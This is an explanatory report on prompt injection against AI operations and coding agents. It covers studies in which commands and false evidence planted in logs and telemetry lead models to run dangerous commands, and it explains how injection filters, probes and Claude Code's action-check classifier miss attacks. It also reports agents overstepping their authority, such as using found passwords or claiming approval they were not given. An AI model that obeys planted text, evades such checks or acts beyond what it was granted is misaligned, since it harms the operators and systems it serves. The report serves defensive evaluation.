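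These changes take little effort, and a team that already uses one of these classifiers should try them, but they don't make a poor classifier good. Without the field names, PIGuard still detected only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections at the 1% threshold. Sheltron's detection rate at that threshold fell from 30.3% to 20.1% with the correct label.

Removing field names could also hide useful information from an administration assistant's classifier, such as the fact that a sentence came from a visitor's web request. The application can keep the names in the assistant's copy of the output and remove them only from the classifier's copy.

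Liu's figures will not hold exactly in a working system. The tools were simulated, and real outputs are longer and messier. This matters because formatting alone can change the false-positive rate twentyfold. All the attacks were stock examples from benchmarks. Liu also chose where to plant them in τ-bench, and a different place, such as customer reviews, might have favoured other classifiers. Liu tested no commercial services, so the study gives no detection rates for the filters that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell.

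### Probes that learn the conversation

Probes don't read the text itself, but they may still have trouble with unfamiliar formatting. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic already runs probes on tool outputs in many of its products. In October 2026, they showed that the usual way of testing probes also has a serious flaw.

Kale and Vishwanath examined a version of the test in which the positive examples are the moments just after an agent has read an injection, as in the work of Dong and colleagues. The negative examples are all the other moments in the same attacked runs. The two groups differ in more than the injection, because AgentDojo's injections tend to arrive at predictable points and make the tool output longer.

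To find out how much these differences matter, Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier that uses only seven numbers, such as how many messages came before and how long the latest output is, without the text or the activations. In applications it was trained on, its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98, almost as good as the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. In new applications it still reached 0.91 to 0.96. A near-perfect score on this test therefore doesn't prove that a probe has detected an injection.

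Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, had raised a similar concern about one web-browsing agent. For injections in text, four numbers gave a perfect AUROC of 1.000, while the probe scored 0.705 and 0.771 in two settings. One of the four was the difference in length between the attacked prompt and its clean version. That difference reveals which prompts were attacked, and no operator would have it. Kale and Vishwanath's seven numbers would all be available in a working system, so their result is the stronger warning.

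Testing on new attacks or applications, as Dong and colleagues did, doesn't remove this shortcut if injections arrive at similar points in both sets of data. Kale and Vishwanath instead compared five cases at the same moment of the same task:

- Real attack: the injection as AgentDojo formats it.
- Plain-text attack: the attacker's request without that formatting.
- Clean twin: the same moment in a run with no injection.
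- Look-alike: a harmless notice in the attack's formatting.
- Harmless instruction: a request to a human reader.

A good probe flags only the first two, but at the default threshold the standard probes also flagged most of the others. They did respond partly to the injection itself, since in familiar applications they scored a real attack above its clean counterpart 87% of the time.

As a remedy, Kale and Vishwanath propose adding harmless examples, which they call matched negatives, to the training data. These include clean runs of the same tasks, so that appearing late in a conversation no longer predicts an attack, and look-alikes, so that formatting doesn't either. They also added plain-text attacks as positive examples. The table gives the median percentage flagged across six open models. The last row covers the attacks that had fooled the agent, with a stricter threshold that flags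 1% of normal outputs in the training applications.

| Case | Familiar applications: standard probe | Familiar applications: matched negatives | New applications: standard probe | New applications: matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Look-alikes | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instructions | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Plain-text attacks | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |
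| Attacks that fooled the agent | 79 | 95 | 80 | 82 |

The drop in false alarms comes mostly from the new data. Kale and Vishwanath also used a slightly different kind of classifier, but when they trained it on the old data, it still flagged 59% of clean twins in familiar applications. The new data contributed less to the improvement in the last row. The new classifier trained on the old data already caught 91% of the successful attacks there, so the matched negatives in the new data added only four points.

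In new applications, the corrected probe had a low false-alarm rate but missed 42% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold. Results also varied greatly between models. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean twins, the probe caught 96% of attacks on Qwen3-8B and 31% on Qwen3.5-9B. A company therefore can't assume that a probe will work on its own model just because it worked on a similar one.

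How much the correction helps depends on the threshold. Suppose 1% of tool outputs contain an attack and every flag triggers a one-second check by a slower system. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the standard probe would require about 315,000 checks per million outputs, which would take 88 hours. The corrected probe would require about 74,000, which would take 21 hours. The difference is much smaller at a strict threshold because few clean twins score high enough to be flagged. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold using a new application's own normal traffic, the standard probe caught 87% of successful attacks and the corrected probe caught 74%, with a similar number of checks.

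Instructions in harmless text remain a problem. Kale and Vishwanath estimated what would happen if half of all normal outputs contained an instruction to a human reader, which is plausible for an assistant that reads runbooks and compiler messages. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the corrected probe's checks would rise from 74,000 to 191,000 per million, and the standard probe's from 315,000 to 611,000. They projected these figures from their test cases and did not measure them on real traffic.

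Matched negatives also helped a text classifier that only counts words and word pairs. In familiar applications, they reduced its false alarms on look-alikes from 81% to 4%. In new applications, it caught 87% of successful attacks with a threshold set on the application's own traffic, compared with 74% for the corrected probe. With the threshold from the training applications, it caught 38%, compared with the probe's 82%. A company that can collect its own normal traffic may therefore not need a probe.

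These results all come from AgentDojo, which reuses the same attacker bank account or e-mail address within an application. Screens may owe part of their high detection rate in familiar applications to recognising these details. Adaptive attackers also lower such scores. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time.

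### How a team can test a screen on its own outputs

A team can adapt both studies' methods to its own systems without running a language model, unless the screen is a probe or a judge:

1. On a test copy that outsiders cannot write to, run the read-only tool calls that the assistant normally makes, and save the outputs in exactly the format it receives. Include simulated outages, because logs look different when something is broken.
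2. Divide the outputs into two groups by task. Set the threshold on one group, then count false flags and stopped tasks on the other.
3. Put attacks from public benchmarks into fields that outsiders can write in the real system, such as the requested web address. Repeat the calls and label the outputs that have changed. Timestamps and request numbers change anyway, so the comparison has to ignore them.
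4. In the same fields, try harmless text of similar length and formatting, including instructions that belong there, such as a compiler's suggested command. If the screen flags these as often as the attacks, it is probably reacting to something other than the injection.
5. For a probe, also train a simple classifier on position and length alone. If it does nearly as well, the test is too easy.

The team needs many harmless outputs to show that a classifier's false-positive rate is low. If the classifier flags none out of n, its rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, so its rate could still be about 0.9%. To show that the rate is below the 0.025% calculated earlier for tasks with 40 outputs, a team would need about 12,000 harmless outputs with no flags. Copies of the same log message don't count as separate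 evidence.

Liu also advises checking whether a classifier's developers trained it on the attacks in the test, or on data from the same source. Most developers don't publish enough to tell. In that case, the team can test it with attacks that first appeared after the classifier's release, which can't have been in its training data.

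## Do models and filters cope with text planted in logs and telemetry?

Much of what researchers know about planted text comes from general-purpose agents that pay bills, book travel or answer shoppers' questions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of language models in network and IT operations, notes that this is true of its own evidence.

Two studies used administration data instead. *LogJack* (Shah, April 2026) planted commands in cloud logs and error reports. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026), the research that Schneier described, planted false evidence in the telemetry of three test applications. In both studies, many models did what the planted text suggested, and the filters missed almost all of it. Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence that removes the text outsiders can write, without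 trying to recognise attacks. It stopped every attack they tried.

### How LogJack tests an assistant

Shah, an independent researcher, stored 42 texts on Amazon's cloud in the places where an assistant would normally look: 17 in application logs, eight in error reports, eight in the output of software builds, six in the logs of small on-demand programs and three in records of account activity. Thirty-two of them contain a planted command. Six commands would run code of the attacker's choice, and the rest would, for example, widen an account's permissions, copy data out or change a setting. The other ten texts are harmless controls with realistic errors. Some of these report incidents that somebody has already fixed, which tests whether a model repeats the old repair.

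The test assistant had three tools for reading this data and two for running commands. Shah's software intercepted every command before it could run, and ended the conversation at the first one it classed as dangerous. Each model worked under three different instructions:

- Active: investigate production problems, with permission to run commands to fix them.
- Passive: the same, but report the findings and do not apply any fix.
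- Encouraged: apply a fix directly once you have identified it.

Eight models processed every text five times under each instruction, giving 160 attack trials and 50 control trials per model and instruction. Shah counted a verbatim execution when the first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one, and separately counted trials with any dangerous command. The table gives percentages of trials, under the active instruction unless the heading names another.

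| Model | Planted command, verbatim | Any dangerous command | Injection detected by the model | Planted command, verbatim (passive) | Any dangerous command on harmless controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 88.1 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 62.5 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 2 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 41.2 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6 | 57.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 4 |
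| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 42.5 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 80.0 | 0.6 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 71.9 | 0.0 | 0 |

### The commands the models ran

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command verbatim, but the planted text still seems to have affected it. It ran some other dangerous command in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the control trials. Claude Opus 4.6 ran the planted command itself in 8.8% of trials. Apart from those trials, there is little sign that the attacks made Opus more dangerous, since it ran dangerous commands slightly more often on the harmless controls than on the attacks.

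Llama 3.3 70B ran a dangerous command in 44% of the control trials, so an assistant like that would be a liability even without an attacker.

Shah concludes that detecting an injection and resisting it are separate abilities, because both Claude models detected most injections and still ran dangerous commands. The totals don't prove this, since Sonnet failed to detect the injection in 45 trials and ran a dangerous command in 31, and all 31 could have been among the 45. An episode with Gemini 2.5 Pro is better evidence. The model called a planted command suspicious, removed the obviously malicious part and ran the rest, which changed a production setting. A count of verbatim executions leaves out such cases.

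Six of the eight models ran at least one command that would have executed the attacker's code. Gemini and Llama each did so in 29 of 30 trials, and the two Claude models never did.

### Telling the assistant not to apply fixes

The passive instruction helped a lot. Models no longer ran dangerous commands on the controls, and every model except Llama ran the planted command in less than 2% of trials. Llama still ran it in 30.0% of trials, against its instructions.

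Tenet had much less success when it told coding agents to treat tool output as untrusted, since they ran the forged fix anyway. Shah's instruction may have worked better because it is easier to follow. A model can usually identify whether a command would change something, but to treat a fix as untrusted, it first has to detect that the fix came from an outsider.

An assistant under this instruction no longer repairs anything, which will disappoint administrators who bought it for that purpose. Shah also measured only commands, so the low rates don't count cases in which the assistant merely recommends the planted command.

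Encouraging the models to act had mixed effects. On the six commands that would run an attacker's code, GPT-4o's executions rose from 22 to 28 in 30 trials, while Llama's fell from 29 to 19. Shah doesn't explain the drop.

### What the filters flagged

Shah also sent every tool result through four filters, which recorded their verdicts but blocked nothing. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 attack texts, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI flagged one attack and one of the ten harmless controls. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails have no score because they did not inspect tool results.

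The filters did flag the same planted content when Shah submitted it without the log around it. Shah argues that these classifiers were trained on openly hostile prompts and that the surrounding log text makes the content look like ordinary operations. This fits Liu's finding that formatting alone can change a classifier's results enormously. But Shah gives no detection rates for the content on its own, and did not test whether the log's style or the amount of harmless text around the command made the difference. The paper also doesn't report the sensitivity settings. Model Armor's most sensitive setting might have caught more, but with more false alarms.

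If the 32 texts are typical of attacks on cloud logs, the true detection rate could be as high as about 11% despite zero detections, which is still far too low for a company to rely on. The false-positive rate of ProtectAI's classifier is much less certain. It raised one false alarm in ten controls, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google's reward programme for security flaws. Google replied that bypasses of its AI safety filters are out of scope, "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". Google was applying a general rule rather than judging this finding. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* had reported that prompt injections and jailbreaks fall outside the programme. Google did not say in its reply whether it would improve the filter. Shah also filed a report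 with Microsoft.

### How much weight LogJack can bear

Shah created LogJack alone and wrote all its texts by hand from experience with cloud operations. Shah used fixed text patterns to decide which commands were dangerous, and did not validate the patterns. A pattern can match a command that changes permissions, but it can't show whether the change was the right repair. This matters most for the column on harmless controls, where some of the commands marked dangerous may have been sensible.

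The confidence intervals are also too narrow. Shah treats the 160 trials as independent, but they are five repeats of 32 texts, and the repeats tend to agree. GPT-4o resisted one text in all five trials and followed another in all five. Shah gives an upper limit of 2.3% for Sonnet's 0%, but if repeats always agreed, there would be only 32 independent observations and the limit would be about 11%. The gap between Sonnet and Llama is far too large for this to matter, but the order of Devstral, Kimi and Opus is uncertain.

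Shah tested an assistant that accepted any command, not a production assistant. If a real one has narrower tools, the rates overstate the danger. They can also understate it. Tenet steered Sonnet 4.6 nine times out of ten in its Cloudflare attack, and SC Media reports that the Datadog attack also ran against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Tenet could tailor its entries to one product, whereas Shah used the same 32 texts for every model. A score of 0% on a fixed set of texts therefore doesn't justify giving a model unrestricted control over a company's servers.

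Newer models, including those announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, have since replaced the ones Shah tested on 9 and 10 April. The filter results could go out of date separately, because the companies can update the filters at any time without renaming the product.

### Other tests on logs and tickets

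Three other studies from 2026 suggest that LogJack's high rates are not peculiar to its author's texts. The largest, *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), used 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. Attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three production models. The attackers' aims included hiding their activity and raising false alarms. Combining input filtering, stricter instructions and output checks cut successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still succeeded.

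In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on network tickets, alerts and logs. Without a defence, the models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack trials. Safety instructions, reminders and marking the untrusted text reduced this to between 18% and 26%. These measures are worth having, but roughly one attack in five still succeeds.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini without tools. The model only had to classify security logs, summarise them or recommend a response, and an attack counted as successful if, for example, the summary left out the intrusion. The average success rate was 26.6% with a plain prompt and 11.8% with the strongest defence. Some kinds of planted text never worked, while one succeeded in 96% of undefended summaries. Summaries were the most vulnerable of the three tasks, so an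 assistant can do harm even if it only explains logs.

### How false telemetry makes a harmful repair look reasonable

Pasquini and colleagues planted a wrong explanation of a fault and a matching repair, a technique they call "adversarial reward-hacking". An assistant's job is to find a cause and a remedy, and the planted entry offers a shortcut to both.

The outsider's bad requests cause a real burst of errors, which may also set off the alert that starts the assistant's investigation. The assistant then finds both the rise in errors and an entry that accounts for it in the telemetry. The suggested repair, such as installing a different version of a program, is routine for administrators.

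The assistants often made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the assistant looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker had not supplied, and included it in its explanation. A person asked to approve the repair would see correct internal details that no outsider should know, and could easily conclude that the assistant had investigated the problem carefully.

The planted entries were not especially well hidden. Pasquini and colleagues point out that there was no legitimate reason for the log to contain such advice, and that the entries looked malformed. A careful engineer reading the raw log would probably have been suspicious of repair advice in a field for user names, but the assistant usually did not treat it as suspicious.

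### Results on three test systems

Pasquini and colleagues ran the tests on AIOpsLab, a benchmark that runs complete applications with realistic faults. Its three applications are a social network made of more than twenty services, an online astronomy shop and a hotel booking system. They combined each application with two assistant designs, ReAct and Flash, and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Flash also supervises the workflow and can take past failures into account. The attacker tried to get the assistant to carry out one of three repairs: adding a malicious source of software, downgrading a program to a vulnerable version, or weakening a security setting. Each combination was run five times, for a total of 180 trials.

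On average, the assistant proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of trials. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1, the better model. Even Flash with GPT-4.1 proposed it in 82.2% of trials.

The application made as much difference as the model. Attacks succeeded in 97% of trials on the social network, 92% on the shop and 82% on the hotel system. The hotel system logs only request URLs, and URL encoding garbled much of the planted text. This protection was accidental, but it suggests that logging less of what outsiders send gives attackers fewer opportunities to plant instructions.

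An attack counted as a success if the assistant proposed the attacker's repair, whether or not anyone carried it out. OpenAI's o4-mini, a language model, judged whether the repairs matched. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes, but a sample that small still allows for an error rate of up to about 15%. Such errors would change the overall results only if most of them went in the same direction.

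For comparison, Pasquini and colleagues took the combination that was easiest to attack and replaced the false evidence with ten standard prompt injections from public sources. None succeeded. In about half of these runs, the assistant identified the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures. A company that tests its assistant only with well-known injections could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

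The attack also worked when Flash with GPT-4.1 inspected the systems on a schedule rather than in response to an alert. Flash proposed the attacker's repair in 11 of 15 runs.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the planted entries, and DataSentinel caught 15%. All three examined each line of output separately, so a company can't expect to solve the problem by giving its filter smaller pieces of text. In *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, an article for the RSA security conference's website, Koetzle and Pasquini attribute the misses to the filters' training on attacks that look quite different, not to a fault in the filters.

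### How AIOpsShield removes outsiders' text

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, uses the structure of logs instead of a classifier. A program's log entries follow a limited number of patterns, in which only certain fields contain text from users. If the defender knows which fields those are, software can blank them out before the assistant reads the log, without judging their contents.

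Suppose that the online shop from the earlier examples installs it. The first four steps take place before the assistant goes into service:

1. A crawler lists the pages, forms and other entry points through which an outsider can send something to the shop. The operator adds any that the crawler has missed.
2. A second program sends requests to all of them, with a unique and harmless marker in every field it can fill. It also requests pages that do not exist.
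3. AIOpsShield collects the resulting logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker. Wherever the marker turns up, an outsider can write. In the shop's error log, it appears in the requested address.
4. For each kind of entry that contains the marker, a language model writes a template that separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary. It gives each part a label, and AIOpsShield notes which parts are untrusted. Software tests the template on entries filled with random characters and sends it back to the model if it fails. For strictly structured formats such as JSON, ordinary code derives the template and the model only supplies the labels.

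The other steps happen every time the assistant asks for telemetry:

5. AIOpsShield intercepts the data and compares each entry with the templates.
6. In entries that match, it replaces the content of each untrusted field with its label and a number, for example "Requested page 7". The same content always gets the same number.
7. It puts the entry back together and passes it to the assistant. The stored log stays as it was, so a person can still read the original.

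The assistant can still see when each request failed, which error occurred and that somebody asked for page 7 three hundred times. It can't see the sentence that the outsider put in place of the page's name, whether it was a command or false evidence. There is no threshold to set. The language model in step 4 is not exposed to attackers either, because it works from the operator's own test requests.

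The set-up produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel system and 132 for the astronomy shop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded because AIOpsShield had removed every planted text before the assistant could read it.

This is a strong result, but the test favored the defense. AIOpsShield finds the writable fields with the same crawler and request program that the researchers built for the attack. If those tools miss a writable field, the attack doesn't use it, so the test can't reveal the gap. An attacker with different tools might find it.

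### What the assistant loses

Pasquini and colleagues also tested whether AIOpsShield makes an assistant less successful when there is no attack, using 12 AIOpsLab tasks and running each three times. Flash with GPT-4.1 succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

The 12 tasks were not a very demanding test of AIOpsShield, though. The assistant never solved five of them in either version, so its performance on those could not drop. All 12 involve one of two faults, a user account missing from a database or a misconfigured network port, and an assistant can diagnose both without reading what customers typed.

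Other faults do depend on such text. If a link on the shop's own site contains a misspelled address, the misspelling causes an error for every customer who clicks on it. With AIOpsShield, the assistant could report that page 7 keeps failing but couldn't explain why. The same goes for a form that crashes only when a name contains an accent. The administrator could look up the original entry, which takes a minute if the assistant points to the right one. The researchers claim that user text has limited value for diagnosis, which is probably true of most infrastructure faults but not of many application bugs.

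### What AIOpsShield cannot cover

The templates cover only the fields the set-up discovered. A new version of the shop's software may log something the old one didn't, so the operator would have to repeat the set-up after updates. Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage because they can read their own source code and an outside attacker usually can't. That argument is reasonable for software the company wrote itself, but weaker for a company that runs dozens of programs from other suppliers and has never examined their code.

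The researchers accept that AIOpsShield may fail to remove everything when log entries have no regular structure for a template to capture. They also can't guarantee that every generated template is correct for all possible inputs, so they suggest that a person check them. One modest application had 132 templates, which would be tedious but reasonable to check by hand.

AIOpsShield does not protect against an attacker who plants text in one of the assistant's tools or compromises its software suppliers. Its set-up would also miss text that an authorised user adds to a resource tag, because the crawler starts from the public interface. Runbooks are even harder to protect, because the assistant needs their full wording, and blanking out the parts that somebody could have tampered with would leave it nothing to follow.

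The Sentry attack would also be difficult to stop this way, because the entire error report comes from outside. A template could treat the whole report as untrusted, but developers connect an agent to Sentry so that it can read these reports. Firewall logs present a similar problem when an analyst wants to know what a blocked request was trying to do. In the Cloudflare case, AIOpsShield would have kept Tenet's planted text from the agent if its templates covered the firewall's log, but it would also have withheld the contents of every genuine attack that the analyst had asked the agent to review.

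## How does a classifier check commands before they run?

No matter what an assistant has read, it can change the online shop's server only through a tool call, and an action check can stop that call before it runs. The best-documented example of such a check is auto mode in Claude Code, one of the coding agents that Tenet steered with forged error reports. Claude Code is made for writing software, but it can run shell commands, so an administrator can also use it to restart services, change cloud permissions or edit a live configuration.

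In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands. Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and, over time, stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. Users could turn the requests off, but then nothing checked the commands. Auto mode checks commands in the user's place, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the default for terminal sessions on every plan.

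### One layer warns and the other blocks

Auto mode combines an input screen with an action check. The input screen, a probe on Anthropic's servers, scans file contents, web pages, command output and other tool output before the agent reads them. If some text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to the context that the agent should treat the text as suspect and return to what the user asked for. The text itself stays in the context, so the agent can still follow it. Anthropic gives no separate detection rate for this probe.

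The action check can stop the agent, but not every tool call goes through it. Claude Code sorts the calls into three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read and search files, run immediately. So do commands that the user has allowed with a rule, although auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review and undo them later through version control.
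3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

Almost anything an administration assistant does to a running system belongs to the third tier. The exception is a command the administrator has allowed with a narrow rule. Anthropic warns that such a rule can still let a destructive option through, and offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier but adds some delay.

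### The two stages of the action check

The classifier is an LLM judge that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. In the first stage, it answers with a single token, yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the judge receives the same input again with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. The second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first.

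The judge works from a written policy. Part of it is fixed and explains how to work out what a command does. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge has to evaluate the script and not just the short command that starts it. A company can edit the rest, which lists the systems it trusts, the actions to block and any exceptions.

In March, the default policy had more than twenty blocking rules. The current list is much longer, and many of its rules cover infrastructure changes, such as deploying to production, granting cloud permissions, removing machines from a cluster, or changing DNS records, which direct a domain's traffic. Tenet's planted texts led agents to download and run a package and to redirect a domain. Two of the rules cover these actions, and neither the developer nor the analyst had asked for them, so a judge that applied the rules correctly would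 have blocked both, though Tenet's demonstrations did not test this.

The built-in rule against sending private data outside applies whatever the user says, but a user can override most other rules by describing the exact action. Anthropic gives the example of a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. A request to force-push a branch authorises it, but a request to clean up the repository does not.

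### Why the check doesn't read tool output

The judge reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic removes all tool output so that an outsider's text cannot steer the judge directly. It also removes what the agent has written in its own words, because an agent working to finish its task may persuasively but falsely claim, for example, that the user has already approved the action.

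In the shop, the administrator asked why errors had risen. The judge receives that question, the command that read the error log and the proposed restart, but none of the log lines. It can still detect that the administrator didn't ask for a restart. Anthropic makes the same argument about an agent that reads a planted request to send passwords to a web address and tries to follow it. Sending passwords to an outside address is wrong whatever prompted it, so the judge doesn't need to see the planted text.

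The judge cannot distinguish a restart that the company's runbook recommends from the same restart recommended by an outsider, because the administrator's question and the command are identical in both cases. The check therefore limits a hijacked agent to actions that the policy permits, but the agent can still take any of those actions. For example, if an administrator tells the assistant to restart whatever it needs to, that permission also covers the outsider's restart.

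The judge also can't see facts that appear only in tool output, such as who owns a job that the agent cancels by number. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same recorded actions, with and without tool output. Even when the request stated whose jobs the agent could cancel, the models approved 60% of the wrong cancellations without tool output, compared with 4% with it. None of these actions came from an injection, so the experiment measured the benefit of reading tool output but not the risk.

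When Anthropic also gave the judge tool output and the agent's own messages, it became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request, perhaps because the longer record was harder to read. The judge missed the fewest when Anthropic withheld both of these and the user's messages, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

A better compromise is to give the judge selected facts from a trustworthy source. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks for such work itself and passes the result to the judge. Companies can also attach their own notes to a tool's result. An administration assistant's judge could likewise receive a job's owner or environment name, without any text that an outsider wrote.

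The judge gives great weight to what the user writes. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, reports that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when they put the instruction in the user's message. This is mostly how it should work, but it gives administrators a good reason to let the assistant fetch log entries through its tools instead of pasting them into the chat, where the judge could mistake an injected instruction for the user's own.

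A command can have effects that its text does not show, even if the user requested it word for word. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a deployment program that also overwrote a source file and a database update that also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed both. In the study's alternative, the command first runs in a sandbox, and the approver receives a short report of its effects. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, and the cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019. The method would be harder to use for a command that acts on a remote service, such as a DNS provider, because the sandbox would need a realistic copy of that service.

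### What happens after a block

The agent can normally continue its task after a block. It receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to try to bypass the block. In most sessions, the refusal gives only the name of the rule. A false alarm therefore often sets the agent back by one retry, whereas Microsoft's scan of tool responses stops the agent altogether.

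After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limits how many times an agent can keep trying to do something harmful. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on working. The classifier may then keep blocking an action that would end an outage.

The user can approve a blocked action, but has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as telling the agent not to deploy anything before they have reviewed it. The judge then blocks deployments until the user lifts the limit. Anthropic warns that this protection can be lost when the application condenses a long conversation, and recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

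Products differ in what they do when the check fails. Claude Code blocks the action if the check returns no verdict. The data company Snowflake has an assistant with a similar LLM check, which brings up the ordinary approval request after an error or a timeout, according to its documentation, *Permission modes*. Snowflake's approach works better during an outage if an administrator is available to answer the request.

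### The March 2026 figures

Anthropic tested the check on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' work, which Anthropic treated as harmless. The second was 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had authorised. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| Stage | Harmless actions flagged | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data theft missed |
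|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage flags about 850 of the 10,000 harmless actions. The second stage clears about 810 of these, so the full check wrongly blocks about 40, or one in 250. If the errors are independent, a task with 100 harmless actions has a 33% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once.

The second stage also clears some dangerous actions, which is why the miss rates rise. Most users are still better off with both stages. Suppose there were ten dangerous actions among the 10,000 harmless ones, and the miss rates from the 52 real cases applied. The first stage alone would block about nine of the ten, along with 850 harmless actions. Both stages together would block about eight, along with 40 harmless actions. With both stages, one block in six would be correct, compared with roughly one in 90 for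 the first stage alone.

In the 52 overreaching actions, the agent went too far while working on a user's task, for example by using a password it happened to find. No attacker was involved, so the 17% doesn't measure how often the classifier misses prompt injections. A hijacked agent might be easier to catch, because sending data to a stranger's server is more obviously wrong than deleting an old branch, but it might also be harder, because an attacker can choose an action that looks routine.

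The 17% is also imprecise. It amounts to about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Administration requests are often just as vague, since "fix the outage" could cover many commands.

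### How the check compares with people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a controlled comparison with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous would run.

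The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but the classifier's rate stayed the same.

This is strong evidence against relying on people who approve dozens of commands a day, but weaker evidence about an administrator who approves two changes to a production system in a week. The testers had no servers of their own to lose, and people evidently do read some requests properly, since real Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of requests to run an action. The study also used only blatantly dangerous commands, so the classifier would probably catch fewer than 89% of subtle ones.

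Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Both rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary use, because they cover only flagged sessions.

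Three actions that the check blocked inside the company show how it can help in administration. In one case, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. In another, the agent was about to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a Kubernetes cluster runs programs. In the third, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent tried to publish it on a public site instead.

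### Tests with deliberate attacks

Two outside organisations, each working with or for Anthropic, tested auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then repeated the test with attacks it had not shared.

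The miss rate across both groups of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that improvement comes from attacks the developers had already studied. On the attacks Apollo had withheld, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. If its miss rate on these attacks also started at 12%, it would have fallen to just under 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. Because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, the 7% is not a miss rate for ordinary use.

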